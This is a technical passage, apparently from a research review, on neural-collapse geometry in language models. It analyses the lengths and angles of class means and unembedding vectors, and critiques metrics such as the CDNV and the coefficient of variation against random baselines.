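Neither share consistently rises or falls with model size across the 14 models. Abrahao reports a rank correlation between size and the category share of −0.46 in Pythia ($p = 0.29$), +0.80 in GPT-2 and −0.50 in Qwen2.5. The context share tends to rise with size in Pythia, rises across all three Qwen2.5 models and tends to fall in GPT-2. The GPT-2 trend is based on four models, including the degenerate one.

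The shares also give a token-level version of the standard CDNV. If two positions are drawn at random, so that frequent tokens come up more often, the expected squared distance between their class means is twice the between-token variance. Dividing the context share by twice the between-token share gives $0.825/(2 \times 0.175) \approx 2.4$ for Pythia-70M and $0.885/(2 \times 0.115) \approx 3.8$ for Pythia-6.9B. By this measure, the contexts of a token are more spread out, relative to the distances between tokens, in the larger model.

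If collapse simply increases with model size, this is hard to reconcile with the TinyStories results. But the two studies differ in more than the metric, and the difference in how they weight tokens may matter most here. Commas and words like "the", which dominate Abrahao's shares, follow a very wide range of contexts. If larger models pull the contexts of rarer tokens together but leave those of common tokens spread out, both results could be right. Averaging over token types with the standard formula on Abrahao's models would test this.

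Abrahao also repeated the measurement with about 25,000 token types instead of about 550, and the shares barely changed. The context share went from 82.5% to 82.9% for Pythia-70M and from 88.5% to 87.4% for Pythia-6.9B. This rules out an effect of the small sample, but it is weaker evidence about rare tokens than it appears, because each type counts in proportion to its occurrences and the common types still determine most of the result. Changing the corpus also made little difference. On a sample of the Pile, the four models tested had context shares of 83 to 87% and category shares of 6 to 10%.

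Abrahao takes the narrow range of context's share of the variance, 79% to 91%, as a sign that the data determine it and the model's capacity does not. But the remaining share, which distinguishes tokens, varies more than twofold, from 9% to 21%. Model size does not explain that difference, but the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture.

### How much cluster structure is real

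A category share of 4 to 12% is small, but it could still reflect tight, well-separated groups of class means. The usual check is to shuffle the category labels among the tokens and recompute the CDNV. If the real categories score much better than the shuffled ones, the grouping seems to capture real structure. The structure looked very strong by this test, with ratios in the hundreds under the standard formula and up to 700,000 with $k = 2$.

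Much of that ratio arises because shuffling brings the category means closer together. Suppose the class means have variance $v$ around their centre, and each shuffled category contains $n$ of them. The mean of a random group has variance of about $v/n$, so the squared distance between two such means is about $2v/n$. The CDNV of the shuffled categories is then about $v/(2v/n) = n/2$. Ten equal groups of 55 tokens would give about 27, and ten groups of 2,440 tokens would give about 1,200. The shuffled score therefore gets worse as the vocabulary grows, and the real categories look better by comparison whether or not they have become tighter.

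K-means adds to the effect because it divides data into compact groups even when the data has no separate clusters. For example, if points on a line follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and are split at the mean, each half has variance $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$, and the squared distance between the two means is $8/\pi \approx 2.55$. The CDNV is then 0.14, which looks like a fairly clean separation, although the points form a single cloud that is densest at the split.

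Abrahao therefore replaced the class means with random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance, which keeps the overall shape of the cloud and removes any clusters. K-means and shuffling on these points gave most of the original ratios:

| Sample | Real class means | Random points with the same covariance |
|---|---|---|
| About 550 token types | 20 to 31 | 12 to 25 |
| About 25,000 token types | 703 to 865 | 458 to 769 |

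The ratios for the random points are 57 to 92% of the real ratios, so the class means are only 1.1 to 1.75 times as clustered as the random points.

This comparison is strict and may understate the real structure. If verbs and nouns form two distant groups, they stretch the cloud along the line between them, and the random points are stretched the same way because their covariance matches. Real categories can therefore raise the baseline's score, so the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 is a lower limit. Abrahao also found about ten times as much category structure in trained models as in untrained ones. A comparison with covariance-matched points cannot show this difference because those points already have the shape that training produced.

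## Lengths of the class means

In a simplex ETF, all centred class means have the same length. Equinormness is the degree to which they do, and Wu and Papyan measure it on a logarithmic scale. For each token $c$ they take

$$\ell_c = \log \|\mu_c - \bar\mu\|$$

and then compute the coefficient of variation over the vocabulary, which is the standard deviation of the $\ell_c$ divided by their mean. The coefficient is zero when all the lengths are equal. For image classifiers, Papyan and colleagues had used the coefficient of variation of the lengths themselves. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a few very long class means, but it also makes the result depend on the unit of length.

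### Growth on TinyStories

In the TinyStories grid, the centred class means lengthen with width and training, and slightly with depth. Some of the growth with width follows from the architecture. Just before the output matrix, GPT-Neo normalises each vector so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1, then applies a learned rescaling. If the rescaling stays the same, increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 makes a context embedding four times as long, which adds 1.4 to its log length. The average log length rises by only about 2 across the grid, so width alone could explain most of the increase.

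The coefficient of variation falls as models get wider and deeper, which Wu and Papyan interpret as improving equinormness. In deep models with long training, the coefficient eventually levels off as width increases.

However, the coefficient can fall without the lengths becoming more equal. Multiplying every context embedding by $s$ adds $\log s$ to every $\ell_c$. The standard deviation stays the same and the mean changes, so for $s > 1$ the coefficient falls, provided that the mean was already positive. The $k = 2$ CDNV has a similar dependence on scale. Suppose that the standard deviation of the log lengths stays at 0.5 while the typical length rises from 20 to 107:

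| | Typical length 20 | Typical length 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log length | 3.00 | 4.67 |
| Standard deviation of log lengths | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Length one standard deviation below the mean | 12 | 65 |
| Length one standard deviation above the mean | 33 | 176 |

The coefficient drops by more than a third, but the longer class mean in the last row is still 2.7 times as long as the shorter one above it. This is a calculated example of how the metric behaves, not a measurement. The value 107 is the average length in one of Wu and Papyan's largest models, but 20 and 0.5 are made up.

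No published figure separates the two effects. Wu and Papyan plot the average log length and the coefficient in separate figures, but never the standard deviation alone. Multiplying the two values for the same architecture would give a rough estimate of it. If the average log length is still rising where the coefficient plateaus, the standard deviation must be rising too, and the class means are becoming less equal in length. Either the standard deviation of the log lengths or Papyan and colleagues' original coefficient would show whether the lengths are becoming more equal, because neither changes when all the vectors are rescaled.

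### Which tokens have short means

A class mean can be short because its contexts lie near the global mean, or because they lie far from it in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. For example, if all of a token's contexts lie at distance 1 from the global mean, half in one direction and half at right angles to it, the class mean lies 0.71 from the global mean.

Wu and Papyan expected this kind of cancellation for homonyms, whose meanings appear in different contexts. They list 15 homonyms for the same model as the first names above. The average length over all tokens is 106.9, and 13 of the 15 are shorter:

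| Token | Length of centred class mean |
|---|---|
| wave | 43.5 |
| well | 55.3 |
| light | 74.4 |
| bank | 90.8 |
| row | 103.0 |
| date | 111.7 |
| match | 114.7 |

The 15 homonyms average 80.7, about a quarter below the overall figure. That fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The token numbers again belong to the forms without a preceding space, so the table leaves out most ordinary uses of "bank" or "light". The table also has no comparison group of words with one meaning and similar frequency.

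Token frequency could strongly affect the length of a class mean. Sampling error adds about $\sigma^2/N$ to the squared length of a class mean with $N$ examples. If a token occurs only once, its class mean is a single context embedding, so no averaging reduces this error. The average of 106.9 counts every token type equally, so rare tokens may raise it.

Abrahao directly measured how the length of a class mean relates to token frequency, one layer before the last. In all 14 downloaded models, frequent tokens tend to have shorter class means, with rank correlations between length and frequency of −0.25 to −0.38. Each token had to occur at least 50 times, which limits the sampling error but does not remove it. If context accounts for 85% of the total variance and differences between class means for 15%, a typical squared length is 0.15 of the total variance, and sampling error at 50 occurrences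 adds about $0.85/50 = 0.017$, or 11% of that length.

The choice of centre can also produce a negative correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its class mean. Suppose one token has 90 positions and a class mean at 0, and another has 10 positions and a class mean at 10. The average over positions is 1, so the frequent token's mean is 1 from the centre and the rare token's is 9 from it. The unweighted average of the class means is 5, and both means are 5 from it. Abrahao centres category means on the average over positions. If the token-level correlations use the same centre, some of the link with frequency comes from the centring.

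### Why unequal classes get unequal lengths

In the unconstrained features model, unequal class sizes lead to unequal lengths even at the best solution. A class with $n$ examples has one unembedding vector but $n$ context embeddings, and the penalty applies to all of them. Suppose that the unembedding vector has length $a$, that each embedding has length $b$ and points the same way, and that their dot product must equal some score $s$. Ignoring the other classes, the cheapest solution minimises

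$$a^2 + n b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad ab = s,$$

which gives $a = \sqrt{s}\,n^{1/4}$ and $b = \sqrt{s}\,n^{-1/4}$. For a large class, it is cheaper to lengthen the single unembedding vector and shorten the many embeddings.

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out the full solution for two class sizes when the penalty is vanishingly small. They call it simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI. Up to a common scale, every example has a score of $1 - 1/C$ for its own class and $-1/C$ for each of the others, however unequal the classes are. Contexts still collapse onto their class means, but the lengths and angles depend on the class sizes. When half of the classes are $R$ times as large as the other half, the squared lengths of the large classes' vectors, relative to those of the small classes, are

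$$\frac{\|w_{\text{large}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{small}}\|^2} = \frac{(1-\frac{2}{C})\sqrt{R} + \frac{q}{C}}{(1-\frac{2}{C}) + \frac{q}{C}}, \qquad \frac{\|\mu_{\text{large}}\|^2}{\|\mu_{\text{small}}\|^2} = \frac{(1-\frac{2}{C})\frac{1}{\sqrt{R}} + \frac{1}{Cq}}{(1-\frac{2}{C}) + \frac{1}{Cq}},$$

with $q = \sqrt{(R+1)/2}$. For ten classes and $R = 100$, the large classes have unembedding vectors 2.4 times as long as those of the small classes, and class means about a third as long. As the number of classes grows, the ratios of the lengths approach $R^{1/4}$ and $R^{-1/4}$, as in the simple calculation.

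Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier with imbalance ratios $R$ up to 100. The networks came closer to SELI than to a simplex ETF, but they approached it more slowly as the imbalance increased. The class means fitted SELI less well than the unembedding vectors did.

In SELI, as in Abrahao's result, frequent tokens have shorter class means. But SELI's assumptions, which include at least $C - 1$ dimensions, only two class sizes and perfect classification of the training data, are far from language modelling. Real weight decay also acts on the network's weights, not on the embeddings. In a model that normalises its last layer, individual embeddings before "the" cannot simply shrink, so their mean becomes short mainly when they point in different directions. The correlation between token frequency and mean length could therefore have a different cause in language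 models than in SELI.

### Minority collapse

When the penalty is stronger, the best solution may no longer classify every example correctly. The unembedding vectors of all the small classes can then merge, which is called minority collapse. Fang and colleagues proved that they merge in the limit of an infinite size ratio, and found the finite threshold ratio numerically. The threshold is lower with fewer small classes or when the vectors have less total length, which corresponds to stronger weight decay. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that with a small enough penalty, the vectors merge only as the size ratio goes to infinity.

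The merged vectors also have nearly the same length. In Fang and colleagues' image networks at the infinite ratio, the lengths of the small classes' unembedding vectors varied by less than 0.02%. Equal lengths among rare classes therefore suggest good performance only if the vectors also point in different directions.

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, looked for a related effect in language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on film reviews. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. The loss averaged over token types, which gives rare tokens equal weight, rose from 0.066 to 0.163, so the loss increased more for rare tokens. The effect was small at a weight decay of 0.1, where the loss averaged over token types was 0.070. Per-token accuracy stayed near 98.7%, which suggests that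 the rare tokens did not merge completely. Pinto and colleagues did not measure the lengths of the vectors.

### Weight decay and the size of a category

Abrahao applies the same kind of theory to categories of tokens and obtains a different ordering. Let category $k$ contain $T_k$ token types, and let $\bar w_k$ be the average of their unembedding vectors. The total penalty on the unembedding vectors splits exactly into two parts:

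$$\sum_c \|w_c\|^2 = \sum_k T_k \|\bar w_k\|^2 + \sum_c \|w_c - \bar w_{k(c)}\|^2.$$

The first part counts a category's average vector once for every token type in it. Giving 1,000 nouns a shared component of length 1 adds 1,000 to this part, while giving 10 determiners one adds 10. How often these words occur affects the prediction loss but not this part.

With only these two categories, the choice between them depends on the difference $\bar w_1 - \bar w_2$. The cheapest way to produce a given difference satisfies $T_1 \bar w_1 + T_2 \bar w_2 = 0$, so

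$$\frac{\|\bar w_1\|}{\|\bar w_2\|} = \frac{T_2}{T_1}.$$

The determiners' average vector is therefore 100 times as long as the nouns', whatever their frequencies.

For more than two categories, the theory predicts an approximate ranking instead of exact ratios. In one of Abrahao's examples, three categories account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the text and have penalties in the ratio 3:2:1. Their class means have lengths of 1.08, 1.42 and 1.89, so the least frequent category has the longest. SELI would give the most frequent category the longest class mean, because it penalises all categories equally. Abrahao's theory also predicts shorter class means for categories with more types, but this effect is weaker and disappears as weight decay goes to zero.

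The derivation assumes that context determines the category but not the choice of token within it. Abrahao acknowledges that this assumption is false for trained models and uses it as an idealisation.

### Tests on trained models

Abrahao tested the predicted ordering on the unembedding vectors of four models, with two samples of tokens and groupings into 10, 20 and 50 categories. In all 24 combinations, categories with more token types have shorter average vectors, with a median rank correlation of −0.54. The correlation stays negative in all 24 when category frequency is held fixed, with a median of −0.50. When the number of types is held fixed instead, the correlation between frequency and vector length has no consistent sign. The 24 results come from only four models, so they are not independent.

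The test does not exclude a simpler explanation. Vectors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when averaged, so the average of $T$ such vectors of equal length is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ times as long as each one. Even random categories would therefore have shorter average vectors when they contain more types. On logarithmic axes, this effect has a slope of −0.5, or a shallower one if the vectors share a common component. The measured slopes are between −0.03 and −0.36, whereas the exact two-category solution has a slope of −1. Abrahao reports no shuffled baseline for the unembedding vectors, and running one would show how much of the ordering is due to averaging.

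Holding category frequency fixed does not isolate the effect of the number of types either. If two categories are equally frequent, the one with more types must have rarer tokens on average. A negative correlation could therefore reflect token rarity.

Abrahao found that category means are shorter for more frequent categories in all 14 models, and compared this result with a shuffled baseline. The shuffle exchanges category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, so it keeps each category's size and approximate total frequency. The correlation between category frequency and mean length averages −0.61 for the real categories and −0.44 for the shuffled ones, so the shuffle reproduces about 70% of it. The real correlation is more strongly negative than the shuffled average in 13 of the 14 models. This suggests a modest effect beyond what the shuffle reproduces, although models in the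 same family share a tokenizer and are not independent.

Abrahao did not train any models without weight decay, so its role remains untested. The optimiser is another possible cause. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) showed that Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, can lower the scores of rare tokens even without weight decay. A rare token receives many small downward updates and an occasional large upward one. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient size. This estimate is highest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward update most.

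In Kar's simplified model of a closely related optimiser, with a common setting and 4,096 tokens per step, a token that occurs about 12 times in a million ends up with 77% of its correct probability, and a token ten times rarer ends up with only 3%. With the same setting but Pythia's larger batches of 2.1 million tokens, the 77% figure applies to a token that occurs about 24 times in a billion, so this bias would affect far fewer tokens.

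Kar also proved that Adam moves the average of the unembedding vectors, whereas plain gradient descent without weight decay leaves it unchanged. When the output matrix is separate from the input embeddings, this shift does not change the predictions, but it can change the length of every uncentred vector. A direct test would train the same model with and without weight decay, using both optimisers, and compare the centred lengths. Wu and Papyan's grid allows a partial test because it includes the same architectures trained at two strengths of weight decay that differ by a factor of 200.

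## Angles between the class means

A simplex ETF also requires every pair of centred class means to form the same angle. The direction of token $c$'s centred class mean is $u_c = (\mu_c - \bar\mu)/\|\mu_c - \bar\mu\|$. The interference of two tokens is the cosine $u_c^\top u_{c'}$, which is 1 if their directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Equiangularity is the degree to which all pairs of tokens have the same cosine.

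### Why the angles cannot all be equal

Suppose that $C$ unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine $a$, with $a < 1$. The squared length of any weighted sum of them is

$$\Big\|\sum_c x_c u_c\Big\|^2 = (1-a)\sum_c x_c^2 + a\Big(\sum_c x_c\Big)^2.$$

If the weights $x_c$ add up to zero, the last term vanishes, and the sum is the zero vector only if every weight is zero. There are $C - 1$ independent ways to choose weights that add up to zero, so the vectors need at least $C - 1$ dimensions. The 29,233 tokens of TinyStories would need at least 29,232 dimensions, but Wu and Papyan's widest model has 1,024.

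More vectors fit if the cosines must be equal in size but may differ in sign. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives the upper limit as $d(d+1)/2$ vectors, which is 2,080 at width 64 and 524,800 at width 1,024. Even below this limit, a suitable arrangement may not exist. Such an arrangement would also contain both acute and obtuse angles, so the tokens would not all be equally far apart.

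The cosines cannot all be very small either. Let $M = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c u_c u_c^\top$, a matrix whose $d$ eigenvalues add up to 1 because every $u_c$ has length 1. Averaged over all $C^2$ ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, the squared cosine is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is at least $1/d$, and it equals $1/d$ only if the directions fill all dimensions evenly. Leaving out the $C$ pairs of a vector with itself gives a lower bound on the root-mean-square (RMS) cosine:

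$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} (u_c^\top u_{c'})^2} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{C-d}{d(C-1)}}.$$

When $C = d + 1$, the right-hand side is $1/d$, the absolute value of each cosine in a simplex ETF. Liu, Liu and Gore use the same expression, which goes back to Lloyd Welch in 1974, as a lower bound on the largest cosine.

For comparison, directions drawn independently and uniformly at random have an expected squared cosine of exactly $1/d$:

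| Width | Smallest possible RMS cosine | RMS cosine of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1249 | 0.1250 |
| 256 | 0.0622 | 0.0625 |
| 1,024 | 0.0307 | 0.0313 |

Random directions have an RMS cosine within 2% of the minimum at every width. A high RMS cosine would therefore show that the class means fill the space unevenly, but a low one would be little help in distinguishing an optimal arrangement from a random one.

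### What the average cosine measures

In the TinyStories grid, average interference falls as models get wider and deeper, down to a plateau of roughly 0.001. Wu and Papyan found the plateau easier to see in models with less training. Average interference in a simplex ETF with 29,233 classes is −0.000034, so a fall towards zero could look like progress towards a simplex ETF.

However, subtracting the global mean largely determines the average, whatever the model has learned. The earlier derivation of the simplex ETF's cosine also works without equal angles. With $v_c = \mu_c - \bar\mu$ for the centred class means,

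$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c v_c\Big\|^2 = \sum_c \|v_c\|^2 + \sum_{c \neq c'} v_c^\top v_{c'}.$$

If all the vectors have length $r$, the $C(C-1)$ products in the second sum add up to $-Cr^2$, so the average cosine is $-1/(C-1)$ regardless of the individual angles.

If four class means lie on a line, two at +1 and two at −1, then two pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1. The average is $-1/3$, the same as for the corners of a regular tetrahedron, even though the four classes have merged into two and a classifier could not separate the merged ones.

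Abrahao proves this centring identity and uses it to retract an earlier claim that the category means of language models approach a simplex ETF. The evidence for that claim was an average cosine close to $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ categories, but any $K$ centred vectors of similar length have an average cosine close to this value. The identity holds only approximately when the centre is a weighted mean and the categories differ in size.

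If the lengths differ, the average cosine can take other values. Vectors at 3, −1, −1 and −1 are centred, but three of their pairs have a cosine of −1 and three have a cosine of 1, so the average is 0. In general, with $\bar u$ for the average of the directions $u_c$,

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{C\,\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{C-1}.$$

Average interference therefore depends only on the number of classes and on how far the directions are from canceling. The directions can fail to cancel only if long and short class means tend to point in different directions. For a 12-layer model of width 1,024 trained for ten epochs, Wu and Papyan report an average interference of +0.000519, which corresponds to a $\bar u$ of length 0.024. Token frequency may contribute to this small imbalance, since frequent tokens tend to have shorter class means.

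The interference values for the 38 first names discussed earlier come from the same model. All are negative, between −0.0047 and −0.0083, and Wu and Papyan explain them in the same way as the names' low CDNV. If each value is a name's average cosine with all other tokens, it is much further from zero than expected by chance, since most such averages would lie within 0.0004 of zero for random directions. But the 38 names make up about a thousandth of the vocabulary, so these averages give almost no information about the angles between the names. They indicate that the names point slightly away from $\bar u$, at an angle of about 105 degrees.

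### Why the coefficient of variation rises

Because the average cosine carries so little information, Abrahao recommends judging equiangularity by the spread of the cosines around their average. Wu and Papyan measure this spread with the coefficient of variation, which rises with depth and, less regularly, with width. They interpret the rise as a trend away from equiangularity, with interference becoming concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. They mention as one possible reason that a simplex ETF is impossible.

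A simpler explanation lies in the coefficient's denominator, the average cosine. In the model with an average interference of 0.000519, the lower bound on the RMS cosine means that the standard deviation is at least 0.0307. The coefficient is then at least 59, however well the class means are arranged. If the average reached the simplex ETF value and the spread were as small as possible, the coefficient would be about −900, so it cannot measure progress towards that geometry.

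The coefficient can rise even when the cosines become more similar. In an invented example, the average cosine falls from 0.02 to 0.001 and the standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.035. The standard deviation has shrunk by almost three-quarters, but the coefficient has risen from 6.5 to 35. Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem in image classifiers by plotting the standard deviation itself. For the TinyStories models, multiplying the published coefficient by the published average would give a rough standard deviation.

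### Even spreading over a sphere

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, proposed a replacement for the simplex ETF that works for any number of classes. They hypothesise that the centred class means become equally long and that their directions spread out like charges that repel one another on a sphere. The directions then minimise a total energy, the sum over all pairs of a function that grows as two points approach each other. One of their choices for this function is the logarithm of the inverse distance,

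$$\log \frac{1}{\|u_c - u_{c'}\|} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2 - 2\,u_c^\top u_{c'}\big),$$

which is −0.69 for opposite directions, −0.35 for directions at right angles, and grows without limit as two directions merge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the best arrangement in three cases. With at most $d + 1$ classes, it is the simplex ETF, for a broad family of energy functions. With $2d$ classes, it is a cross-polytope, with one vector in each direction along every axis. As the number of classes grows without limit in a fixed number of dimensions, the best arrangements approach a uniform distribution over the sphere. The cases in between usually have no simple formula. The team tested the hypothesis on image classifiers. One of these networks classified all ten handwritten digits using only two dimensions, and its average energy came close to the calculated minimum.

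Jiang and colleagues call their arrangement for large numbers of classes a softmax code. It maximises the separation of the worst-separated class, so a single poorly separated class matters more than it would in an average over pairs. In the plane, a softmax code is a regular polygon. For more than $d + 1$ and up to $2d$ classes, corners of the cross-polytope are enough to form one. Jiang and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of classes, so a vocabulary much larger than the width is not in itself a serious obstacle.

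It is unclear how far either theory applies to language models. Jiang and colleagues point out that image networks trained with weight decay did not reach equal lengths and equal spacing when there were many classes. This is evidence against the hypothesis of Liu, Yu and colleagues in that setting. The theory of Jiang and colleagues fixes the length of every vector and divides the scores by a temperature that approaches zero. The TinyStories models were trained with weight decay and an ordinary softmax, and their unembedding vectors could vary in length.

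When the distances are unequal, it also matters which classes are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional last layer on pictures of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The four class directions formed a cross, and cats and dogs ended up next to each other in all five runs. When they fixed the output vectors so that cats and dogs were opposite, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. The geometry was equally uniform in all three cases, so a uniformity statistic could not have predicted the difference. The choice of neighbours probably matters more in a vocabulary, where many tokens are near-synonyms or variants of the same word.

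### Uniformity in the TinyStories models

Wu and Papyan apply the logarithmic formula to every pair of class means and find that the average falls steadily as models get wider and deeper, which means the directions are moving apart. The coefficient of variation, their measure of hyperspherical uniformity, also falls consistently with width and depth. Because this measure improves where equiangularity seems to get worse, they consider it more useful when there are too many classes for a simplex ETF.

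The two measures are more closely related than their opposite trends suggest. When the cosine is small,

$$\log\frac{1}{\|u_c - u_{c'}\|} \approx -0.347 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_c^\top u_{c'}.$$

The standard deviation of the log distances is therefore about half that of the cosines. Their average stays near −0.347, so the absolute value of their coefficient of variation mainly follows the standard deviation. The coefficient for interference is the standard deviation of the cosines divided by an average that shrinks towards zero, so it can rise even when the standard deviation falls. Unless the log-distance coefficient falls only very slightly, the cosines in larger models are probably becoming more alike, and equiangularity is improving even though the interference coefficient rises.

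The logarithm adds sensitivity to close pairs, which is why Wu and Papyan chose it. Suppose that at width 1,024 every token has ten near neighbours with a cosine of 0.8 and that all other pairs are random. Compared with fully random directions, the neighbours raise the standard deviation of the cosines by 11% and that of the log distances by 38%. But they change the average log distance by less than 0.001, because each token has more than 29,000 other pairs.

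### Comparison with random directions

Random directions also become more uniform as the width increases. Their cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the coefficient of variation of the log distances is approximately

$$\frac{1/(2\sqrt{d})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,\log 2}.$$

This gives 0.18 at width 64 (closer to 0.19 without the approximation) and 0.045 at width 1,024. The coefficient for the widest TinyStories model would therefore be a quarter of that for the narrowest even if training had no effect on the angles.

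No study of language models has subtracted this baseline from the angles between class means. Wu and Papyan plot only the measured values. Abrahao compares the separation of categories with that of random points, but does not make this comparison for the angles. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that the usual random initialisation already distributes the directions of an image classifier's output vectors uniformly. In their experiments with 100 image classes, the energy of these vectors was close to its minimum from the start of training.

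The width trend is therefore weak evidence of learned uniformity. Part of the trend could still be learned if the class means are much less uniform than random directions in narrow models but nearly as uniform in wide ones. Dividing each measured coefficient by the random value for the same width would test this without any new training.

The baseline depends only on width, so it does not explain the trend with depth. At a fixed width, a falling coefficient means that the class means fill the available dimensions more evenly or that fewer of them are very close together. The trend with depth is therefore better evidence that training has an effect, although the deeper models probably also received more weight updates.

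Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, give a theoretical reason to expect the opposite effect. They extend the unconstrained features model by multiplying the free vectors by several weight matrices in a row, with nothing nonlinear between them, and train without weight decay. With three or more matrices and at least four classes, the simplex ETF is only a local optimum, even if there are enough dimensions for it. Solutions that use fewer dimensions lose less of their size in each multiplication. With ten classes and four matrices, a solution that uses two dimensions evenly produces scores about 20 times as large overall as a simplex ETF with parameters of the same total size.

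Under some further assumptions, the best solution as the number of matrices goes to infinity arranges the classes as a regular polygon in a plane. This is the softmax code for two dimensions, although the network has enough dimensions for a simplex ETF. Garrod and colleagues also found an opposing effect in randomly initialised networks, where greater width favours solutions with more dimensions.

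If a language model had the same bias towards few dimensions, its class means would overlap more than the width requires. Class means confined to 100 of 1,024 dimensions would have an RMS cosine of at least 0.10, compared with a minimum of 0.031 if they used all 1,024. On TinyStories, uniformity improves with depth, which gives no sign of such confinement. These measurements do not contradict the theory, because transformer layers are nonlinear and the model of Garrod and colleagues does not include text.

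The largest cosine between any two vectors distinguishes optimised directions from random ones better than the RMS cosine does. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) generated sets of random vectors and sets optimised by gradient descent to make their largest cosine as small as possible. Extending Guha's fitted formulas to 29,233 vectors in 1,024 dimensions gives a largest cosine of about 0.17 for random vectors and 0.065 for optimised ones, while the RMS cosines would differ by at most 2%. Class means in a good language model may not resemble either set, because the means of related tokens can be expected to stay close together.

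### Overlap between unembedding vectors

Unembedding vectors take much less computation to measure than class means, because they are rows of a stored matrix and require no text. Liu, Liu and Gore computed the cosines between all pairs of rows in the output matrices of four model families: Meta's OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), the four sizes of GPT-2, and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). These sizes extend far beyond those of the models whose class means have been measured.

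They found that the mean squared cosine is roughly proportional to $1/d$, so doubling the width $d$ roughly halves it. They did not fit a line to the data, which are noisy. They interpret the result as a sign of strong superposition, in which a model represents many more items than it has dimensions, with some overlap between all of them. Every token's row has a length clearly above zero, which supports the claim that the models represent the whole vocabulary.

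Random directions have a mean squared cosine of exactly $1/d$, so the $1/d$ trend does not show that training arranged the vectors well. Liu, Liu and Gore compared trained and random vectors in their toy models, small networks that compress and reconstruct artificial features. In most of these networks, the absolute cosines of the well-represented features varied less than those of random vectors, but they varied more when a few features were much more frequent than the rest.

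The same comparison for language models would need no new measurements, because Liu, Liu and Gore recorded the variance of the absolute cosines for each output matrix. For random directions this variance is about $0.36/d$, and a smaller value would mean that the cosines are more equal in size than expected by chance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the analysis treats each token as one basic feature, and that the derivation for the toy model is not a theorem about trained language models.

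Liu, Liu and Gore also use the unembedding vectors without centring them, whereas Wu and Papyan centre theirs. Adding the same vector $a$ to every unembedding vector adds $a^\top h$ to every token's score for a context embedding $h$, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But it changes the cosines between the vectors, and a large shared component can bring them all close to 1. Some of the measured overlap may therefore have no effect on how well the model distinguishes tokens.

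Guha's measurements suggest that this matters in practice. For each of several dozen models, Guha reports the mean of the cosines between input embeddings plus two standard deviations. The three smallest Qwen2.5 models use the same matrix for input and output, so for them the figure also describes the unembedding vectors. The mean squared cosine is always at least a fifth of the square of Guha's figure, which gives a lower limit:

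| Model | Width | Guha's figure | Mean squared cosine, at least | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.026 | 0.0011 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.260 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |

The lower limits fall roughly in proportion to $1/d$, but they are about 20 times the random values. Overlap can therefore fall with width as expected while the vectors remain far from evenly spread. Guha found that nearly all models with such high figures use the same matrix for input and output, and that their average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Subtracting the mean row before computing the cosines would show how much of the overlap comes from a shared component.

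In models with separate matrices, Guha's figures apply only to the input embeddings. A token's input and output vectors are then nearly at right angles, and the cosines between output vectors have a noticeably different distribution. These models still show why a random baseline is needed. Guha observes that wider models tend to have smaller cosines, but in Llama 3.1 the baseline falls faster than the measured figure:

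| Model | Width | Guha's figure | Same figure for random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

The Llama embeddings overlap more than random vectors do when both are measured with the same statistic. Guha concludes that trained embeddings pack directions more efficiently than random vectors, but bases this on comparing the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines in trained models with the largest cosine in random sets.

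The results for unembedding vectors may not hold for class means. Class means depend on the text used to compute them, and a rare token's few contexts can largely determine the direction of its mean. The two sets of vectors would have the same angles under exact self-duality. Without it, class means could be crowded together while the unembedding vectors are well spread, or the reverse. Measuring both in the same pretrained models, with the same centring and a random baseline for each width, would show whether their overlaps change together.

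## Alignment of class means with the unembedding vectors

Self-duality compares each class mean with the unembedding vector of the same token. For token $c$, Wu and Papyan measure it with the cosine

$$\alpha_c = \frac{w_c^\top(\mu_c - \bar\mu)}{\|w_c\|\,\|\mu_c - \bar\mu\|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Papyan and colleagues had used a distance between the rescaled vectors instead. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\alpha_c$, so it contains the same information.

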